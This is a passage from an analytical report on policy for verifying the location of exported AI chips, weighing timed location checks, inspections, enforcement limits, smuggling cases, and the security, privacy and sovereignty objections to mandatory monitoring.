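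1. The vendor looks for a fault in its own service and checks whether other servers at the site still answer.
2. It asks the cloud company for an explanation. Most alerts should end here, with a repair record or a server that comes back online.
3. If the explanation is poor, the vendor or exporter sends the serial numbers to BIS. The Chip Security Act could make such reports compulsory.
4. BIS compares the report with what it already knows about the company.
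5. An officer visits the site and asks to see the server.
6. If the company can't produce it or account for it, BIS can impose a fine, refuse future licences or add the company to the Entity List, which restricts the US goods a foreign party can receive. The Justice Department handles criminal charges.

BIS already follows the later steps when it gets a lead from other sources. In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, lead author on CSET's September report, listed those sources as trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and earlier inspections abroad.

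The second step fails if the vendor doesn't know who has the server. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. However, they must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they can't deliberately avoid finding out. A series of unanswered checks would probably count as a warning sign, so monitoring would make it legally riskier to fill another order from the same customer.

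CNAS proposed in 2025 that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership. CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

### Where cases stall

BIS became suspicious of Megaspeed without a location check. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that US officials identified "suspicious activity" in 2024. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases. The US Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

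Prosecutors announced charges on 8 December 2026, about two years after the first suspicions. Gooding reports in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows Over Megaspeed* that they allege Shuwei Shao worked with two defendants in the Supermicro case to divert servers to China for Megaspeed and others. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* describes Shao as the head of a Chinese electronics company.

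Timed checks could have given investigators a list of the missing chips' serial numbers, which might have saved them months. But the investigators would still have had to search warehouses, trace owners and build a case that would stand up in court.

BIS has few people for this work. Avellar and Grunewald blame a small budget and outdated technology, though they don't say how many officers are stationed abroad or how many inspections those officers complete. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. They think this would not fully close the gap, even if Congress approved it. Transformer describes a crackdown on smuggling as "almost impossible" with the agency's current resources.

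The November rule gives the same agency more licence applications to review. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule leaves open how the government will measure its success and how much of the problem BIS could solve by enforcing existing controls better.

### A thousand false leads a week

Location checks would add to this workload. If a vendor monitors a million chips and 0.1% of them fail to answer each week for innocent reasons, the result is:

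1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false leads a week

If an officer needed two hours to close each alert using records alone, BIS would need 50 full-time officers. If every alert required a visit and an officer could make two visits a week, it would need 500. The real cases could also be hard to find among the false ones. If smugglers diverted 10,000 of the million chips over a year, about 190 would disappear each week, and roughly five out of six alerts would be false.

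The vendor can reduce the number before BIS gets involved. Chips in the same server usually stop responding together, so 1,000 unresponsive chips might mean only 125 servers to ask about. Most should also start responding again. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, operators of a million chips would replace about 87 a week.

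If replacement were the only innocent reason for a chip to stay silent permanently, more than nine-tenths of the chips behind false leads would eventually respond, and a vendor that waited a month before reporting would send BIS about 87 false leads and 190 real ones a week. The actual number of false leads would be higher, because operators also retire and store chips. The replacement rate is also uncertain, since it is based on only about five GPU replacements a year.

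Waiting is risky too, because a smuggler can ship a server to China in much less than a month. A sensible system would shorten the waiting period when more chips are involved. For example, the vendor could give an operator a month to explain one silent server, but only a day to explain a hundred.

### Which methods the two September reports favour

Both reports from September 2026 compare timed checks with the alternatives. CSET assessed physical inspections, video inspections, chips sent in by mail, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip remotely. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

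CSET then compared the cost of those two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks, so the result doesn't depend on one cost estimate. But the simulation only measured detection, and BIS would still need to investigate the diverted chips. CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine timed checks with a small number of physical inspections.

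Avellar and Grunewald considered ten methods that they think BIS or companies could introduce within about a year. Their study is broader because it also covers who is using the chips and for what purpose.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forge the documents |
| On-site inspection | High | Set up replicas |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Replace the video with a synthetic feed |
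| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Stage the tour or fake the video |
| Random requests to return chips | High | Send a replica or a relabelled chip |
| Timed location checks | High | Use a fast private line or take over a landmark |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Conceal the real owner |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Fail to report a customer |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Set up a front company with a plausible business |
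| Audits of computing power sold to each customer | Medium | Split the work between cloud providers |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results. A "high" rating means that even a well-resourced buyer with links to a state would struggle to evade the method. That rating seems generous for timed checks, since the paper describes several ways around them and notes that they can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. CSET is more cautious. It expects timed checks to improve enforcement, but warns that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

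The reports disagree most clearly about inspecting returned chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective, while CSET rejects mail-in inspections on security grounds. The disagreement may depend on whether staff check only the returned chip's serial number or also its signed identity.

Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run the landmark servers, while CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's proposal suits the market better because Nvidia earns money from the sales it would be monitoring.

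CSET advises BIS to let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria at first. BIS could then make one method compulsory after a testing period. Avellar and Grunewald would use timed checks continuously, occasionally confirm the results by video, and save on-site inspections for risky exports and suspicious results. Because BIS has few staff, they want private auditors to do much of the work. BIS would first have to create a system for accrediting them.

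### How many chips to inspect

An inspector at a large site doesn't need to examine every chip. Suppose 5% of the chips are missing and the inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the full list. Each has a 95% chance of being present, so the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The answer is nearly the same for a site with 2,000 chips or 200,000, because it depends on the share of chips missing. Smaller thefts are much harder to detect. If 1% were missing, a sample of 60 would reveal it only 45% of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%.

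The inspector has to choose individual chips at random. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so an inspector who picked eight servers and examined all 64 chips inside would have only a 34% chance of finding that any chips were missing. The inspector should instead choose chips from 60 different servers.

In the Megaspeed audit, Nvidia's staff initially couldn't find about 37% of the chips. A request to see seven randomly chosen chips would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of these. But the sample would not have shown whether the missing chips were in China or in another Megaspeed warehouse, where Nvidia later said it had found most of them.

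Random return requests use the same arithmetic but don't require an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who had sold it to China would struggle to get it back in time. They argue that this would add little to the normal work of replacing chips, but that is true only if requests are rare. At the rate in their source, a site with 1,000 GPUs would replace four or five a year, so returning 60 would equal about 13 years of replacements. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending the owner spare chips.

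### Serial numbers, cameras and seals

A serial-number audit is quick but only as reliable as the labels and the list. The replica servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried the right stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who shows them around and test whether the equipment works.

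They also want the company to submit its inventory, a map of the racks and its shipping records before a visit. The request could warn a dishonest operator that inspectors are coming, which is Rehman's objection to predictable visits. BIS could avoid this by collecting the documents from every large site on a fixed schedule. It already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres that have its advance approval to receive chips.

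Inspecting by video is cheaper than traveling to the site, but an operator could replace a live feed with AI-generated images. Auditors can make this harder by asking for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular rack. Nuclear inspectors have used fixed cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and laser scanners that detect movement around guarded items. If auditors combined these systems, an operator would have to deceive several at once.

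An inspector could also put a tamper-evident seal on a server or rack, so that nobody could remove a chip without breaking the seal. This would make the next visit faster, because the inspector could check the seals and open only a few servers. But someone could still move the entire sealed rack to China, and without a camera, nobody would see a broken seal until the next visit. Technicians would also have to break seals for ordinary repairs and record each case. These seals protect the enclosure, and according to O'Gara and colleagues, protecting the chip itself against well-resourced attackers still requires research.

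None of these methods reveals chips at undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald compare this with nuclear inspections in Iraq, which focused on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded by using a wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, that could include customs records, company ownership and the electricity supply at a buyer's site.

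### What the checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald, using figures from IAPS, estimate that the firmware for timed checks would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, compared with an average price of $34,000 for Megaspeed's chips. CSET calls the overall cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

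Following up alerts could cost as much as running the servers. With 1,000 false alerts a week, two hours of work on each and staff costs of $100 an hour, follow-up would cost about $10.4 million a year, excluding on-site inspections. The vendor and its customers would bear some of this cost if they resolved most alerts themselves.

### Detection without recovery

If a check places a missing chip in Shenzhen, US officers can't seize it there. Chinese authorities have little reason to help, since selling the chip in China breaks no Chinese law.

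The best chance of recovering a chip is before it arrives. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in transit in June 2026, but a timed location check doesn't work on a server in a crate. Physical trackers do. I-Connect007 reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden them in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Five people in the server supply chain said they knew of trackers in Dell and Supermicro shipments containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Most were in the packaging, but in one 2024 case they were inside the servers. Such trackers can also lead investigators to the people who receive the shipment.

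Chips that BIS has licensed for China are there legally, but their licences require sellers to identify later users and restrict resale and remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these conditions as very hard to verify inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and hide the real user behind a shell company.

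### Whether enforcement deters smugglers

Since the US can't recover chips from China, detecting them is mainly useful for discouraging resellers and cutting off their future supply. How much it discourages a reseller depends on what the reseller has to lose. Suppose a shell company makes $5,000 on each smuggled chip. If Nvidia cuts it off after an order of 1,000, its owners have already made $5 million and can start another company. An established server maker or cloud provider would lose a business that is much harder to replace.

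Fines have a similar limitation. Compute Law Blog gives a maximum civil penalty of $374,474 per violation, about the price of 11 chips at Megaspeed's average. The law allows a fine of twice the transaction's value if that is higher, which would be $68 million for 1,000 chips. A shell company with no assets would not pay either fine. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising, while government training and outreach for exporters have slowed.

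The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also pressure governments. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. That threat might persuade a government to investigate shell companies that US officers can't easily reach.

There is little sign so far of strong deterrence. CNAS (2023) forecast that smugglers would be able to move thousands to tens of thousands of chips into China a year, but it later estimated that 140,000 were smuggled in 2024. After prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Malaysian officers were still intercepting falsely declared servers in June and October, and C4ADS found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China.

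These cases don't show how much smuggling there would have been without enforcement. They also predate Nvidia's requirement for location checks, so they can't show whether those checks deter anyone. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could discourage some smuggling, but that the exact amount was "unknowable". Prices would be indirect evidence. If checks made smuggling harder, the gap between a chip's price in Singapore and what dealers charge in Shenzhen should widen, although a rise in Chinese demand could have the same effect.

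## Security and privacy objections to mandatory monitoring

Compulsory checks would also affect buyers who never smuggle anything. Critics fear that attackers could exploit the checks, that the data would expose customers' business, and that foreign owners would lose control of their own machines. These risks depend on which of three functions a rule requires, although both sides often argue about "tracking" and "backdoors" as if every proposal worked the same way.

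| Function | What an attacker could gain | What a fault would do |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a timed message | A rough location for an identified chip | The chip fails a check but keeps working |
| Sending telemetry | Records of where machines are and how hard they work | The records have gaps or errors, but the chips keep working |
| Refusing to run | The power to stop other people's chips | Working chips stop |

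### A new way into every chip

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, argued in 2025 that the Chip Security Act could make American chips less secure. Government, military and infrastructure systems in the United States and allied countries use the same chips that are sold to other buyers, so an attacker who found a flaw in a required function could try to exploit it in all of them. The flaw could remain in older chips for years. The group fears that attackers could use the function to locate or disable sensitive chips.

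A timed location check would add relatively little for an attacker to exploit. The chip only has to sign a random number of fixed length, and GPUs that support attestation already do something very similar. To reduce the risk further, the server could start the connection, so that its firewall wouldn't have to accept unsolicited messages, and the firmware could reject any message of the wrong length. The firmware should also sign location replies with a separate key, so that nobody could trick the chip into signing something that would pass as an attestation.

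Some risk would remain, because the part of the chip that signs the replies would probably also protect the device key. An attacker who used a bug to take over that part might copy the key, and every chip with the same firmware would have the same bug. The firmware that handles attestation already carries this risk, but a location check would expose such code to the internet more often.

The objection that location verification would reveal where chips are is weaker. Anyone who can reach a server over the internet can already time its replies, and researchers estimated a rented B200's location to within 44 km of its data centre without involving the GPU. A signed reply from the GPU would also reveal the chip's identity, which could link the server to a sales record. A military site could avoid this by leaving the function off and accepting inspections instead. The June 2026 version of the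 Act wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, though a vendor might still ship the same firmware to all customers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also warned that security mechanisms would need extra components and power and would slow chips down. A timed check should slow them very little. A chip that answered 20 messages an hour and took 1 ms to sign each answer would spend about half a second a day on signatures. Encrypting all the traffic between chips, as a fixed set of chips might require, could slow them much more.

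Telemetry software gives attackers another way into servers. Nvidia designed the Fleet Intelligence agent only to read data, but operators install it with full administrator rights, so an attacker who put malicious code in an update could use it to take over the server. At eight GPUs per server, the 100,000 GPUs Nvidia monitors would be in about 12,500 servers, all running the same program. Operators can inspect an update before they install it, but many probably won't.

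A function that can stop chips from running is far more dangerous than one that only monitors them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) points out that Nvidia GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, and calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". If an attacker could stop every GPU of one model, a hospital without backup equipment could lose a scanner while treating patients.

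Supporters of the Chip Security Act largely accept this argument but say it doesn't apply to the bill. As Transformer noted in 2025, neither timed checks nor the Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor. The Act also covers data-centre chips, so many of the devices on Nvidia's list would fall outside it. However, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the case when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring them.

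The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law had more reason to worry about the original bill, which told officials to study ways to alter smuggled chips, than about later House versions, which dropped that instruction. Critics can still argue that once every chip has a compulsory security function, a later Congress could more easily extend it. Representative Foster's plan to stop chips from booting without a licence shows that this concern is plausible.

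### The Clipper chip

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and Nvidia compare these proposals with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted phone calls but let the government listen with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Officials who obtained both halves of the chip's key could decrypt the call's key.

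In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in this design. The receiving chip verified the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed and then make an encrypted call that the government couldn't decrypt. The attack didn't help outsiders listen to calls, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor.

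Clipper is therefore a better warning about owners evading a check than about hackers exploiting one. The comparison with timed location checks is also weak because the government's store of Clipper keys could unlock private conversations, while a location verifier needs only the chips' public keys. Someone who stole those public keys couldn't use them to read the chips' data or impersonate a chip, though the verifier's location records could still be sensitive.

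The comparison with Clipper fits remote control better, because the security of many machines would depend on a few secrets that their owners don't control. If a regulator could send a signed order lowering the limit on how many other chips a chip can connect to, anyone who stole the signing key could send the same order to every chip.

Clipper also failed commercially. Only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. Phone buyers could easily choose a product without the chip. Buyers of advanced AI chips, however, have few alternatives to American designs, though Nvidia is concerned that this may change.

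Nvidia distinguishes software that customers choose and control, such as a "find my phone" feature, which it considers acceptable, from a permanent control in the hardware. Fleet Intelligence clearly belonged to the first category when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, but this has been less clear since Nvidia began requiring it of neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud can still stop the software agent, but it may then be unable to buy more chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the November changes as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The changes don't include a hardware control or a kill switch.

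### The risk from anti-clustering software

Anti-clustering software is riskier than a timed location check because it restricts what a chip can do. The added risk depends on who can change the limit after the sale.

A fixed set of chips needs no outside commands, so an attacker couldn't send one over the internet and a regulator couldn't use one to punish a customer. But a fault could make chips in the same set reject each other in the middle of a training run. If chips rent for $2 an hour, each day of lost work on 1,000 of them would cost $48,000. Most of the chips could still run finished models, because that takes only a few chips at a time. If the manufacturer can update the list of chips in the set to replace broken ones, the update process also gives attackers a possible way in.

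An adjustable cap is closer to a kill switch because an order from outside can break up a working cluster, and an expiring licence is closer still. Suppose 100,000 chips each have an 87-day licence, with expiry dates spread evenly, and the licensing service fails for a week. About 8,000 chips will stop if owners renew at the last moment, but none will if they renew 30 days early. Early renewal protects honest owners from outages, but it gives a smuggler an extra month of use before a licence runs out.

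Signed reports of cluster size would not stop any chips from running, but they carry the same kind of risk as telemetry and would reveal more about how an operator has connected its machines.

The draft rule of March 2026 would have applied anti-clustering software to buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips, who often have the fewest security staff. Clusters this small rarely justify a round-the-clock team to deal with a failed update. Limiting each chip to networking with a fixed set of others would suit these buyers better than a licence that needs regular renewal, though it is less flexible.

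### What monitoring data reveals

Nvidia could learn a lot about a customer's business without reading any of its files. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 GPUs and its telemetry shows that customers use them 60% of the time. At $2 per GPU-hour, the company's revenue is about $105 million a year. Nvidia would know this, and how much spare capacity the company has, before negotiating the next sale. Nvidia also operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, so the company could be sending its operating data to a competitor.

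Telemetry can also reveal a developer's plans. If 10,000 Blackwell GPUs ran at a steady 40% of their peak speed for 60 days, an analyst could estimate that the developer had used about 10^26 operations, and would know when the run started and stopped. A sudden rise in a defence ministry's power use might reveal the timing of a military operation. Coordinates and a map of network connections could help an enemy decide what to attack.

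Supporters reply that location checks need none of this. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that a timed check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data, and that the Act would only require companies to detect and report possible diversion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are.

This is a good defence of timed checks but not of Fleet Intelligence, which also collects readings such as power use and memory. The Action Fund itself cites the "huge amount of data" that chips already transmit as evidence that location reporting is feasible. A GPU's temperature doesn't help BIS tell which country the chip is in, so Nvidia could let companies that enrol only for export compliance turn most of these readings off.

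### Who can demand the data

BIS can subpoena business records when it investigates export violations. Because Nvidia is an American company, US courts can also order it to produce records it controls, even if it stores them abroad. A foreign customer might not learn about a confidential request. A promise that BIS has no direct access to the data therefore protects customers only partly, and the surest way to keep records from investigators is not to create them.

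Data-protection law would cover only some of the information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. An administrator's account name is personal data and an internet address can be, but a GPU's temperature is not. Most of what customers would want to hide, such as spare capacity or the date of a training run, is commercial information, which they would have to protect through contracts and trade-secret law.

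Nvidia's duties under the GDPR would depend on whether it acts as a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or as a processor, which handles the data on someone else's behalf. Nvidia might be a processor when it helps an operator find a broken fan and a controller when it uses the same records for its own export compliance. ConductAtlas, which analyses software terms, found that Nvidia's agreement for NIM, a different product used to run AI models, doesn't specify Nvidia's role or how long it keeps the data. An agreement for compulsory monitoring should specify both.

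The GDPR lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or member state law. A US law requiring the data wouldn't qualify, so Nvidia would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest in preventing smuggling. That justification may well cover a few account records, but collecting more than the check needs would be harder to defend.

China's rules are stricter. Its Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without approval from the Chinese authorities. A Chinese company with a licensed H200 chip might therefore need that approval to answer an American audit.

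The Chip Security Act leaves most of these details to the Commerce Department. The June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) directs the department to consult experts in privacy and cybersecurity and to follow best practice in both. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, an earlier version also directed the department to prioritise privacy and confidentiality if it required further mechanisms. These instructions are useful, but the amendment also lets the department keep a record of where exported chips are, and the security of that record would depend on how the department writes and implements the rule.

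### Checks that reveal less

BIS does not need to know a chip's address to apply the Act's June 2026 test, which is whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden country.

| What BIS receives | What it could notice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: the chip is outside forbidden countries | A chip that can't pass the test | A move from Singapore to Malaysia |
| The country | Most moves between countries | A transfer within Malaysia |
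| The site and serial number | A chip missing from its approved site | Who is renting the chip |
| Full telemetry | Unusual patterns of use | Who is renting the chip |

A yes-or-no check could work like this:

1. The vendor gives an independent landmark operator the chips' public keys, but not the names of their owners.
2. The operator times each chip's signed reply and calculates whether it rules out every forbidden country.
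3. It sends BIS the answer and an identification number for the chip, but not the reply time.
4. If a chip keeps failing, BIS asks the vendor who bought it.

With this arrangement, BIS wouldn't see where honest customers keep their chips, and the landmark operator wouldn't have the sales records. But the operator would see each server's internet address, which might identify the owner. An intermediate server could hide the address, but the extra delay might make the chip fail the location check. The arrangement also wouldn't protect customers' privacy if the operator and the vendor secretly shared their records.

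Using more landmarks can reveal more about a chip's location. A single landmark in Singapore may be enough to show that a chip is not in China, while several more might locate it to within 50 km. Regulators could protect customers' privacy by using the fewest landmarks that give a reliable answer, although they would need at least two to guard against a hacked landmark.

Deleting the reply times after a successful check would protect customers, but it would also prevent investigators from comparing a suspicious reply with earlier ones. As a compromise, the data centre could keep the detailed log itself and send the verifier only a daily hash of it. If a chip later failed a check, the data centre would hand over the log, and the verifier could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed it since. The hashes wouldn't reveal whether the data centre had entered false information from the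 start.

Open-source software helps customers check what data they are sending. According to Nvidia, operators can read the Fleet Intelligence agent's code or save a sample of its output on their own machine. They would also need a way to confirm that the program they install matches the published code. These checks don't show what Nvidia does with the data after receiving it, so customers would have to rely on contracts and outside audits.

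### China's summons of Nvidia

China's government was the first to act on fears of tracking. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that buyers of its H20 chips could be tracked and have their chips turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker Hopper chip, for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents.

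According to TRT World, the Chinese regulator mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Its statement didn't identify a specific flaw in the H20. Almost three months earlier, Foster and independent experts had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's products. Supporters of the Chip Security Act used this to argue that the law was practical, while the regulator used a similar claim to argue that the chips were unsafe.

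Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China summoned the company about two weeks after the Trump administration had let it resume H20 sales there, CTV News noted. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law doesn't usually treat a summons as a penalty. The regulator based this one on three laws covering cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia's longer statement against backdoors followed within a week, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

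Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. This supports Nvidia's argument that even a proposal for tracking can damage trust, since Congress hadn't passed the Act and the H20 had no location check. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning encourages this whether or not the risk is real. We therefore can't tell from this episode how a government without its own chip industry would react.

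Public warnings about backdoors evidently didn't end Chinese demand for Nvidia chips, even among buyers close to the state. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion). Many of the projects relied on restricted chips such as the H100 and H200. The buyers included universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. However, some of the projects were only plans, and a buyer worried about tracking could run the chips offline.

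China has since objected to other controls, and in November 2026 its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced its new limits on remote access to chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). That dispute is about who may rent computing power, so making location checks more private wouldn't resolve it.

### Foreign control of domestic data centres

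*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, sets out the sovereignty objection. It discusses the draft rule of March 2026, which it says the White House budget office listed as withdrawn on 13 March. Under such a rule, US officials might inspect data centres in other countries and read their operating logs. The commentary warns that AI infrastructure on a country's own soil could then become, in practice, an American "enclave".

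The commentary also argues that cloud companies may not get chips if they refuse to disclose their customers, and may lose those customers' trust if they agree. Its European example is Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. According to the commentary, the draft rule would have put every Nscale site in Europe under scrutiny from Washington. This is a prediction about a rule that never took effect, so it doesn't show that any European customer has turned away from American chips.

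According to the commentary, a false alarm from a location check could put an honest owner's machine out of use even without a kill switch. General Prohibition 10, a US export rule, bars people from dealing with an item once they know, or have reason to know, that someone has violated export rules with it. Service companies can be liable as well as owners, so a repair company might stop working on a chip if a failed location check made it suspect diversion. BIS could reduce this risk by stating that a failed check alone doesn't establish a violation.

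Supporters can reply that foreign data centres already depend on American companies for firmware and future chips. A timed check would let the United States learn more about these data centres without giving it new control over them. Physical inspections can also include the host country. When BIS agents visited Megaspeed in 2025, Singaporean police went with them. A host government could run one of the landmark servers, as long as BIS could compare its results with those from a server elsewhere.

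These replies are much weaker for adjustable caps and expiring licences. An American company or agency could use them to limit a foreign data centre's computing power during a trade dispute, even if the data centre had followed every rule. A government that wanted secure control of its own AI infrastructure would have good reason to refuse these tools.

### Whether buyers would leave

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law predicts that security and privacy concerns could push countries towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Huang told senators in December 2026 that the United States benefits when the world builds AI infrastructure on American technology. If tracking drove buyers to Huawei, US companies would lose sales and the US government would lose influence over those buyers' chips. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind in quality and scale, so few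 buyers could switch without losing performance, though switching will become easier if Chinese chips improve.

The Foundation for American Innovation predicts the opposite. It argues that the United States could export chips more freely if it were confident they would stay with the approved buyer. On this view, a Malaysian company might gain more from faster licences than it would lose by accepting location checks.

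The Gulf states have accepted tougher conditions than a location check. According to Fudan University, the United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. In November 2025, the US approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These governments evidently wanted the chips enough to accept American terms, but they negotiated directly with Washington. A small company or university has less to offer and may get worse terms.

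In Southeast Asia, businesses have complained about the controls but cooperated with them. Rudometkin, the sales executive who was willing to install Fleet Intelligence, told Martin that the new US rules risked "vilifying an entire region", though he didn't yet know whether they would slow his company's business. He sells the chips, so we can't infer from his view how his customers feel about sending data to Nvidia.

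Nvidia itself has turned some buyers away. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company had more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips. In November, Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction that this would "definitely hurt business". If Nvidia's sales in the region fell, these decisions could explain much of the drop, even if no buyer rejected monitoring.

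Nobody has shown how many sales Nvidia lost in China because buyers feared being tracked. In its filings, Nvidia blames US export controls and licensing for shutting it out of the country's data-centre market, according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese government pressure may also have helped keep licensed H200 shipments far below their ceiling.

Convincing evidence that monitoring drives buyers away would be a customer that could legally buy Nvidia chips but bought something else because of monitoring. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds may produce such cases in 2027. Foreign banks and universities that buy chips for their own use don't have to enrol, so if neoclouds switched to AMD or Huawei while those buyers stayed with Nvidia, monitoring would be a likely reason. A switch to AMD would cost Nvidia money but keep the buyer on American technology. The Chip Security Act would apply to AMD's chips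 too, so buyers couldn't avoid monitoring by switching to AMD.
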